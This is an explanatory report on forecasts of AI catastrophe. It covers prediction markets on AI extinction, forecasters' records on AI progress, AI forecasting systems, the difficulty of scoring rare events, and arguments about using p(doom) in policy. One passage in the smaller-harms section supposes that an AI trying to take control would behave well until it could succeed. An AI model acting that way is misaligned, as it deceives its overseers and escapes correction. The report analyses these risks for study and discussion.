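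Accrue's *Manifold Markets* and *Manifold Creator*, pages on a site that tracks prediction markets, cover Manifold's two biggest questions on AI extinction. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* concerns a million deaths, and its *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* concerns $100 million in damage during 2026. On Metaculus, lbiii (2024) asks *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, and will_aldred (2024) asks *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, where AGI means AI with general human-level abilities.

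| Event | Site | Stakes | Price or forecast | People | Volume | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity before 2030 | Manifold | play money | 5% | 1,105 | Ṁ7.3 million | June 2026 |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | Manifold | play money | 14% | 814 | Ṁ4.2 million | June 2026 |
| Rogue AI causes a million deaths before 2100 | Manifold | play money | 78% | 8 | Ṁ338 | February 2026 |
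| Loss of control of AI causes over $100 million in damage in 2026 | Manifold | play money | 25% | 26 | Ṁ3,000 | May 2026 |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 before 2100 | Metaculus | score only | 2% | 76 | none | October 2025 |
| Humans are extinct five years after AGI | Metaculus | score only | 2% | 142 | none | October 2025 |

The 78% is the most alarming number in the table and is based on the least trading. Manifold gave the million-deaths question several possible dates, and 78% is the total for every answer except "Never". Eight people had traded a total of Ṁ338 on it. The extinction questions have about a hundred times as many traders, but Accrue displays their volume with a dollar sign, so a hurried reader could easily mistake Ṁ7.3 million of play money for $7.3 million.

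Manifold's 5% for extinction before 2030 is far above the 0.3% median that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave for a less extreme event, a tenth of humanity dying by 2030. Anyone betting against 5% can earn very little, so this difference isn't good evidence that Manifold's traders know something the experts don't. Manifold's help text describes its forecasts as "on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability". That would be good accuracy for an event with a 50% chance, but with a 4-point error, a 5% forecast could mean a true probability of 1% or 9%.

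The prices also contradict each other in ways that a deep market with ordinary payouts would soon correct. The Manifold user jack created a question on whether humanity will go extinct from any cause before 2030. It resolves to "No" if a single human is alive anywhere in the observable universe on 1 January 2030. He noted that its price was lower than the price for extinction from AI alone. This didn't surprise him, because he thinks the incentives that usually make markets accurate work in the wrong direction for extinction.

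Metaculus forecasters gave a 33% chance that the population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 27% chance that AI would be responsible if a global catastrophe happened. Together these imply about a 9% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, almost twice the expert panel's 5%. But on a different Metaculus question (jzima, 2017), forecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. These numbers are consistent if most catastrophes leave many survivors, so a reporter could quote 9% or 1% depending on whether they chose AI catastrophe or extinction from any cause.

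The real-money exchanges mostly list markets about other things. The head of an AI forecasting company, writing in the magazine Asterisk (2026), counted dozens of markets about AI on Kalshi and Polymarket, with a total volume of $25 million. They are about which company will have the top model on a certain date, and he judged them too poor to help anyone make a decision. Doom markets are concentrated on Manifold, perhaps because it lets users create questions and the two exchanges don't. Exchanges may also be reluctant to take bets on mass death. According to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*, Polymarket removed a question about nuclear weapons within hours, after close to a million dollars of trading.

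### What studies of accuracy have tested

The main argument for trusting large markets is that more money should attract better-informed traders. The Asterisk study tested this on markets that Kalshi and Polymarket ran between January 2024 and March 2026. It excluded sports and other subjects its author considered useless to decision-makers, leaving 6,797 markets. He compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before each market ended with the eventual outcome. Markets with more volume were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days. He found no statistically significant relationship between volume and accuracy in shorter markets, which made up about three quarters of the sample.

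He suggests that popular questions may attract people who bet for entertainment, or that a few people may account for much of the volume. The second explanation fits a study that Vincent cites. Researchers at London Business School and Yale examined 1.72 million accounts and found that about 3% of traders caused most of the movement of prices towards the truth. The others mainly provided the money that the informed traders won. This suggests that a market's accuracy depends less on how many people trade than on whether a few of them know the subject and can profit from it. On AI extinction, it isn't clear that anyone has such knowledge, and anyone who did could hardly profit from it.

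*Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that 68.2% of the largest Polymarket markets were "well calibrated" a week before they ended. The study started with the 1,000 highest-volume markets and could use 679 of them, so according to the paper, the result describes deep markets, not the whole platform. It also uses an unusual definition of calibration, under which a market passes if its price was within 25 percentage points of the outcome (0 or 100%). A market priced at 30% would fail whether or not the event happened, even if events priced at 30% happened exactly 30% of the time. The study therefore measures how close prices were to the outcome a week before markets ended, which is useful for an election but not for an event in 2100.

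Prices can be wrong in different directions for different subjects. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that prices on political markets are too close to 50%, so unlikely events happen less often than their prices imply. Short-range weather markets have the opposite error. A 5% price on AI catastrophe is therefore probably too high if the market behaves like political markets, but probably too low if it behaves like short-range weather markets. Too few AI catastrophe markets have resolved to show which comparison is right.

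The best long record comes from elections. Vincent notes that the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, were closer to the result than polls 74% of the time between 1988 and 2004. Iowa limited each trader to $500, a safeguard that Kalshi and Polymarket lack, and Vincent says researchers have barely tested those platforms on anything except elections. Asterisk reports that Kalshi's weekly Covid markets attracted about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant arrived and German cases exceeded 35,000, one of those markets was pricing the chance of that many cases at 3%. Events with a 3% chance do sometimes happen, so this doesn't prove the price was wrong. But a thin market on a risk that few people were watching is much more like a market on AI catastrophe than a presidential election market is.

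### Fake trades and disputed outcomes

Some of the recorded volume comes from wash trading, in which people buy and sell the same contracts without really taking a position, often between accounts they control, to make a market look busier. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for it by analysing who trades with whom. It is hard to identify because some honest strategies, such as automated market making, look much the same. According to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025), the researchers estimated that wash trading made up an average of 25% of activity on Polymarket over three years.

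Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers don't consider their estimates definitive. The share of wash trading also changed over time, so you can't correct a particular market's volume by subtracting a quarter. Wash trading doesn't necessarily distort the price, but it makes volume a worse guide to how reliable the price is. Yash Kanoria, one of the researchers, told Fortune that these trades add neither liquidity nor information.

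Traders can also predict an event correctly and still lose money because of how the exchange defines it. Kalshi had a market on when Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, would be out of office, but under its rules his death did not count as leaving. When he died, Kalshi settled the contracts at the last traded price. A price in such a market is the probability that the contract's rules will be met, which can be quite different from the probability of the event in the headline.

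Bettors may even pressure the people who report the facts. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground. Traders had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, under a rule that excluded intercepted missiles. Vincent recounts that bettors who stood to lose money sent Fabian death threats, and that someone offered a colleague a share of the winnings to get the report changed. More than 90% of the volume came after the missile landed, so most of the betting was on how a journalist would describe an event that had already happened.

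Disputes like these may be rare. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, the blogger Scott Alexander's impression was that exchanges had handled them as well as possible. But AI catastrophes will be harder to judge than missiles, because someone has to decide whether AI was the cause. Manifold's question about a $100 million loss of control excludes misuse by humans and systems "operating as designed", but includes "economic harm from market disruptions". If an AI agent did something its developers hadn't intended and technology shares fell by billions, traders could argue for weeks about whether that counted. (An AI wrote the rule, according to a note on the page.)

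### From the exchange to the screen

Readers can't see any of these problems when a news story gives only the price. On 10 October 2026, 24/7 Wall St. told investors in *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) that the 6% figure "carries weight because it reflects actual dollars at risk", but did not say how many dollars. The same contract had traded at 20.4% in June, but much of the fall may reflect the shorter time left for the bubble to burst rather than good news about AI. If traders had thought the risk per day was constant, the price would still have dropped to about 9% by October.

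The same day, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) called the price "far too high for investors with exposure to AI infrastructure to ignore". Its source was a one-line post by Polymarket on X. The article didn't give the market's volume or spread, or define a pause. Readers couldn't tell whether the 40% referred to stopping all training for a month, which would seriously affect chip makers, or delaying one model by a week, which would barely affect them.

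Stories that quote prediction market prices have become common partly because the exchanges have made deals with news organisations. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that since November 2025 Kalshi and Polymarket have signed up CNN, CNBC, Yahoo Finance, Wall Street Journal publisher Dow Jones, and the newsletter platform Substack. The companies have mostly not disclosed who pays whom, or how much.

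The exchanges have a clear reason to want these deals. Several American states say the exchanges are illegal gambling businesses, while the exchanges would rather answer to the federal agency that regulates financial derivatives. Sports account for 85 to 90% of Kalshi's volume, but appearing next to serious news about politics and the economy helps the company argue that it provides a public service.

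CNBC shows a Kalshi ticker alongside its programmes and CNN shows graphics built from Kalshi's data, according to The New Republic's *The Media's Embrace of Prediction Markets Could Be a Devil's Bargain*. CNBC owns a small stake in Kalshi and has added a disclaimer to its stories about prediction markets. But Rupar and Legum (2026), in *How Kalshi infects the news*, found that CNN and CNBC disclosed their financial ties inconsistently. They counted 58 articles on CNBC's site between December 2025 and July 2026 that did little more than advertise a Kalshi market.

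The Wall Street Journal published a similar story in March that led with a 70% chance of American forces entering Iran within a month. Reiss (2026), in *We Need to Kick Prediction Market Betting Out of Journalism*, complains that the story contained only the betting odds and a link to Polymarket. In October, before the midterm elections, CBS added Kalshi's data to its election coverage. Zhang (2026), in *CBS Touts Integration of Kalshi, Their “Prediction Market Sponsor,” Into Election Coverage*, reported that Kalshi was also a sponsor of the network. Viewers may not welcome the change. Sataua (2026), in *Most Americans oppose election betting*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 60% of Americans opposed betting on election results, although people can disapprove of a bet and still find the odds informative.

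### Whether the prices inform anyone

Professional pollsters object that a market gives a single number with no margin of error. Readers can see a poll's margin of error widen when it questions too few people, but a market's price looks equally precise however few traders it has. In Columbia Journalism Review's *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026), Nathaniel Rakich, a former editor at the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, adds that people who see a 70% chance "round that up to a hundred". Readers might just as easily round a 2% chance of AI catastrophe down to zero.

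Reiss's objection would hold even if the prices were perfectly accurate. He argues that stories about odds take space from stories about substance, just as election coverage often focuses on who is ahead instead of what the candidates would do. A story reporting that the probability of human extinction from AI had risen from 5% to 6% on Manifold would have the same fault, because it would leave out what AI systems can do and what companies are doing to make them safe.

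The best argument for quoting prices is that they react quickly and are sometimes more accurate than experts. In June 2025, when President Trump said he was considering a strike on Iran's nuclear programme, many Middle East specialists dismissed the idea. Prediction markets gave a 58% chance of strikes that week, and the bombers turned out to be on their way. A writer in Asterisk thinks the exchanges are most useful for this kind of risk monitoring, and that most people benefit from it through news reports, which give them the probability without a visit to a betting site. He notes that journalists use markets to follow stories that are already big, but he hasn't seen a market alert them to a new one.

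Dustin Gouker, who writes a newsletter about the industry, makes a similar case in Columbia Journalism Review's *Are Prediction Markets Actually Good for Journalism?* (2026). He thinks markets are better than the news media at forecasting, but warns against treating them as a source of truth. Earlier that month, traders had made Ken Paxton the clear favourite in a Texas primary in which John Cornyn came first. They had also expected the American economy to add 60,000 jobs in February, but it lost 90,000. Both markets had plenty of money in them, so thinness can't explain the misses. However, two misses don't show that the probabilities were badly calibrated.

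Gouker's examples and the Iran strikes differ from AI catastrophe because their outcomes arrive within days or months and the people who predicted them get paid. Some questions about AI can also be settled that quickly. A contract on whether a company will pause training this month could become deep enough to be worth quoting, and whirligigbear has published a checklist to help journalists judge when a market is that deep. A contract on extinction by 2100 would still have its lock-up and payout problems however many people traded it.

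## What forecasters' track records show about AI risk

No forecaster has a track record on AI catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened. But people have for years predicted how fast AI would improve. Enough of those predictions can now be checked to show who was right, and most of them underestimated its progress.

In October 2026 Todd scored about 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In his assessment, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. Researchers did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These are some of his comparisons:

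| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task (in human working time) that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
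| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd expected higher scores on the first two tests than most people did, so the typical forecast was even further off than his. He had also predicted 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and writes that AI was more than three years early, which is a slight exaggeration because AI scored 94%. The revenue forecast was off by much less, and Todd's own forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

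Forecasters did worst on unsolved mathematics. The researchers who expected AI to need until about 2054 were wrong by nearly three decades, but people who made their forecasts much later, with better information, also did badly. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year. In November, AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict this sort of progress, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

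Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects the same two-point gain from 10% would be eight points too low.

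### The 2022 tournament, scored

Todd chose which forecasts to compare after seeing the results, which makes it easier to find a pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is a better test in this respect, because the organisers fixed the questions in advance. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Four of them concerned how well AI would do on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and this is how likely the participants had thought the results were:

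| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four questions all depended on language models improving quickly, so anyone who underestimated that in 2022 was bound to do badly on all of them. That makes the results closer to one large mistake than to four. Treating the questions as independent would make the evidence against the superforecasters seem overwhelming, because the chance of getting all four results would be about 1 in 32,000 by their forecasts and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

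The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. These forecasters don't underestimate every technology, so assuming that they do won't correct their forecasts.

Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster did not beat either of two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still did not beat the trend rule, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

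### People who expected fast progress

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in 2025, was too fast overall but closer than most forecasts. It describes a takeoff to superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. Todd's estimate is 70 to 90%. On revenue, the scenario was too slow. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion.

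Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months will happen in six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades famous predictions, suggests a much worse record. By September 2026, one of its five settled predictions had come true, Eliezer Yudkowsky's about the Olympiad gold medal. The site marked three others as missed: Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

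These two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss on the website but as a small error by Todd's rule. The site also deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, and five predictions are too few to say much about anyone. Still, calling the forecasts "only a little" too optimistic seems generous if you needed to know what would happen in 2025.

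Some evidence also goes against Todd's claim that almost everyone was too slow. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast from the project's 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, was 88%, while the best score was 81%. Forecasters underestimated scores on the cybersecurity test Cybench by a larger margin, partly because they expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people.

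The survey's respondents probably follow AI closely, since they sought out a survey on its progress, and they were forecasting less than a year ahead. The evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress is strongest for superforecasters and for forecasts made several years in advance. Forecasts of catastrophe cover much longer periods than that.

### How good AI models are at forecasting

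AI models might do better than any of these people, and there is now good evidence that the best models forecast about as well as top humans on some kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test called ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI systems matched superforecasters on the data questions in May 2026. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from the company Cassi AI had ranked above superforecasters on the market questions, which more often call for judgement about one-off events.

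"Parity" here means that the test did not detect a difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate overall, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The Institute also warns that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would do on newer questions.

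Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update more. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an obvious interest in the result, but the objection is fair. *Not So Fast* also complains that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, were really about data.

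Forecasters in this test, both human and AI, can see the market's price, which is a more serious problem for anyone interested in AI catastrophe. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the score a forecaster would have got by repeating that price. Of these, 442 were clearly worse. None was clearly better after allowing for the number of comparisons, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The Institute's basic models scored 51.5 without the price, on a scale where answering 50% to everything scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, still less than the 70.9 they would have got by copying it.

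There is no heavily traded market on AI catastrophe for models to copy. Those basic models also had no research tools, whereas the four models behind the Institute's risk forecasts search the web, so their forecasts may not be as poor as the 51.5 score would indicate. But a system's rank on ForecastBench is a weaker guide than it seems to how well the system would forecast a question without a reliable market price.

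Metaculus runs a more recent comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, which cannot see the professionals' answers. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported a score of −1.25 on 99 questions in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported −0.26 for the summer. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant. Individual professionals may still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every bot in the summer.

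In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) says he has changed his mind since arguing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. He now works with Preseen, which builds AI forecasters. But he warns that high placings in open tournaments are "more like exhibition results" than the results of strict head-to-head contests.

However, the spring questions all had answers by May. Metaculus's typical examples are how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Such questions have many precedents, and skill at them did not help anyone foresee the Millennium Prize result. Alexander calls AI an anomaly because the methods that work in other fields seem to fail there, for both AI and human forecasters.

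### From faster progress to higher risk

If forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, they may have underestimated the danger too. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel estimated higher risks under rapid progress than under slow progress, so anyone who accepts its figures should worry more if rapid progress looks likely.

In a simplified calculation based on the panel's medians for 2050, there are only two possible worlds, a slow one with a 1% risk of catastrophe and a fast one with a 5% risk. Someone who gives the fast world a 25% chance has a total risk of 2%. If they raise that chance to 75% because of the last two years, the total rises to 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 1% = 4%.

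Their estimate has doubled, which matters, but only after a huge change of mind about AI. Even someone certain of the panel's rapid scenario would only reach 5%. That scenario has AI matching the best humans at physical as well as mental work by 2030, so a record score on a mathematics test shouldn't by itself raise anyone's probability for it from 25% to 75%.

The risk you assign to the fast world matters much more. If that risk is 20% instead of 5%, raising the probability of the fast world from 25% to 75% takes the total risk from 5.75% to 15.25%. A good record of forecasting benchmarks could help you choose between those two probabilities, but it can't help much with the choice between a 5% and a 20% risk.

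The people who better foresaw AI progress also gave higher risks, as a group. The experts in the 2022 tournament thought the AI results were about two and a half times as likely as the superforecasters did, and their median probability of extinction by AI was about eight times as high. But both differences may reflect a general tendency to expect big things from AI. Someone with that tendency would predict both fast progress and great danger, and could be right about the progress but wrong about the danger.

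The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between individual participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risk. The test is imperfect because the 38 questions also covered topics like nuclear weapons and renewable energy, so someone could have been excellent on AI and poor on hydrogen. Still, nobody can defend a high or low p(doom) by pointing out that the best forecasters in the tournament agree with it.

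### Why skill at benchmarks may not carry over

A forecast about what AI can do is different from a forecast about what will happen as a result. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because within five years deep learning would obviously do better than they did. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss, mainly because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows that software hadn't replaced radiologists, but not whether it could read scans better than they could.

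Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So people who greatly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve were about right on its economic effects.

Predicting catastrophe is even further removed from predicting a test score. Before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, someone would have to build a system capable of it, the system would have to get the access it needed, safeguards would have to fail, and people would have to be unable to stop it in time. Benchmarks mostly provide evidence about the first of these conditions. The rest depend on engineering, politics and how people behave under pressure, and someone who predicts FrontierMath scores well may have no special insight into any of them.

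In an earlier essay, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two AI forecasters about one of those political questions, whether the United States and China would agree on a treaty to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave chances of 1% and 2.2%. Alexander's own movement was putting money and effort into such a treaty, and he admits that he dismissed the answers because the question was unlike those the systems had proved themselves on. That reasoning is convenient for him, but it may be correct, since nobody has a record of scored forecasts on treaties of this kind.

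Conditional questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is if progress is rapid, add another difficulty. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. The Institute's researchers are now using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again many times to see what the change does. Nobody can replay the real world, but the game should at least reveal whether a model interprets the question correctly.

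None of this means that forecasters have overestimated the risk. Someone who underrated AI's abilities could also have underrated how hard it is to control. AI has beaten expectations for two years without a catastrophe, but that isn't very reassuring. The panel's experts gave only a 1% chance of one by 2030 even with rapid progress, so they would have expected no catastrophe in these two years.

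### Why rare events are hard to score

Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 10%. If the first disaster doesn't happen, one forecaster gave that outcome 99% and the other 90%. The ratio is 1.1 to 1 in favour of the lower forecast, which is hardly any evidence. The ratios multiply with each disaster that doesn't happen, reaching about 2.6 to 1 after ten. It takes 32 such outcomes to pass 20 to 1, since 1.1³² is about 21.

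A single disaster would favour the second forecaster by 10 to 1 and cancel out about 24 questions where no disaster happened. So a forecaster can easily look good for a long time by giving low probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is partly why the no-change rule did well in the tournament, since many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

The real disagreements over AI are about as hard to settle. In 2022 the superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, and the AI experts' was 12%. If the century ends without a catastrophe, that will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. For extinction, where the medians were 0.38% and 3%, it will favour them by 1.03 to 1.

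This kind of evidence is lopsided. In one tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will barely favour the superforecasters.

The 32 questions also have to be independent, and questions about AI rarely are. Suppose they ask about 32 different disasters that advanced AI might cause in the next ten years, from engineered diseases to attacks on power grids. Perhaps none will happen if the methods for controlling AI work, but several might if those methods fail. In the extreme case, where either all 32 happen or none do, they count as only one question, and the evidence is still only 1.1 to 1. Asking about each of 32 separate years would help more, but it would take 32 years to get all the answers.

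### What smaller harms could add

Events that happen more often settle disagreements much faster. Two forecasters who give 5% and 50% also differ by a factor of ten, but each question where the event doesn't happen favours the lower forecast by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9 to 1. Five independent questions with that outcome favour it by more than 20 to 1. If an event does happen, it favours the higher forecast by 10 to 1.

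Forecasts of smaller harms can also test how much damage AI's capabilities cause, which benchmarks don't measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has made such forecasts about cybercrime. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025. The median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the forecasts are $46 billion and $70 billion. If AI does progress rapidly and losses stay near the lower figures, the experts will have overestimated how much rapid progress adds to this kind of harm. New loss figures will come out every year, but they will be an imperfect test because they also depend on how many victims come forward and on crime that has little to do with AI.

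The panel also forecast a more directly relevant event, the first incident in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance by 2050, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. The outcome of one event would be weak evidence of which group forecasts better, especially between superforecasters and experts. Asking about many smaller incidents, by year and by type, would provide stronger evidence. AI models can answer hundreds of such questions, which would tire human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's automated forecasts already cover several levels of harm from cyberattacks, epidemics and misaligned AI.

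The rate of small AI accidents isn't enough to work out the chance of a catastrophe, which also depends on how much rarer accidents become as they get larger. Suppose AI accidents killing at least 80 people happened once a year. Going from 80 deaths to 800 million, about a tenth of humanity, takes seven tenfold steps. If each step makes accidents ten times rarer, the largest kind would happen once in 10 million years. If each step makes them five times rarer, it would happen once in about 78,000 years, or 128 times as often. Years of records might show which ratio holds between 80 deaths and 800, but they couldn't show that the same ratio holds all the way to 800 million.

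It might well change. Governments could respond to an accident that killed thousands by making larger ones less likely, as some of the panel's experts expect. But an AI system trying to take control would have good reason to behave well until it could succeed, so small accidents would give no warning of the attempt.

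## Whether these probabilities are sound enough to inform policy

Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophe, but governments still have to decide how much to restrict AI, and people who want restrictions often cite a high p(doom). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't rely on such numbers.

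They don't object to academics or companies making these forecasts, but they hold governments to a higher standard because a government that limits people's freedom owes those people an explanation. If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify, the people who lost out could reasonably ask why. "A forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction" would be a poor answer unless the forecaster could explain the 10%.

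### No precedent, no theory and no special knowledge

Most risk estimates are based on past events. An insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to estimate this way. Before 2015 no country had left the euro, but Tetlock argued that a Greek exit could be compared with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. For human extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that AI extinction differs from the other cases only in degree, since no event has a perfect precedent.

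A good theory can make up for missing precedents. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that ended civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The closest equivalent for AI is estimates based on the assumption that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a brain, and on guesses about how much a brain uses. Even if those guesses were right, they would not show whether people could control such an AI.

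The remaining basis for these probabilities is the forecaster's own judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI this century between 0.25% and 12%, while the middle half of superforecasters put it between roughly zero and 1%. One of the written reasons was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with this sort of speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's.

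A forecaster's past success doesn't necessarily make her predictions on a different subject trustworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what you would think if someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. You probably wouldn't believe it, because skill at predicting elections has little to do with aliens.

They also argue that scores can't expose someone who exaggerates rare risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and those probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One reports those probabilities. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so he reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. If they forecast different events, they would need about a trillion forecasts each before she was 95% likely to have the better Brier score.

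The test needs a trillion forecasts mostly because the set-up gives the two forecasters different questions, and it takes that many to average out the luck of who got which. If both answered the same questions, and every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. The second forecaster's probabilities would add up to ten expected events, and only about five would happen. The main difficulty is finding a thousand independent rare events that resemble AI extinction and have known outcomes, which is again the problem of missing precedents.

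### Why the numbers might be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Among people who work on AI safety, stating a high p(doom) can also show commitment to the cause.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about scoring is weaker. Under the logarithmic rule, an alternative to the Brier score, someone who gives 0% to an event that happens receives an infinitely bad score. They conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of her range. But nobody could record that penalty after an extinction, so it gives her no reason to report a higher number.

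Even for events that people survive, the rule rewards people for reporting the average of their range, as their footnote acknowledges. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10% should report about 3.4%. That is the right probability for someone with those beliefs, even though it looks high next to the middle value of 0.1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about how officials respond to these numbers. They think forecasters are turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Experts were bewildered, since 15% would be an appalling risk by almost any other standard.

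A 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. An official who took that number literally might think it justified almost any policy, including a complete stop to AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward is reason enough to believe in God. When the stakes are this large, the conclusion depends heavily on whether there was a good reason to choose 1% instead of 0.0001%.

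### Alexander and Hickman on one-off events

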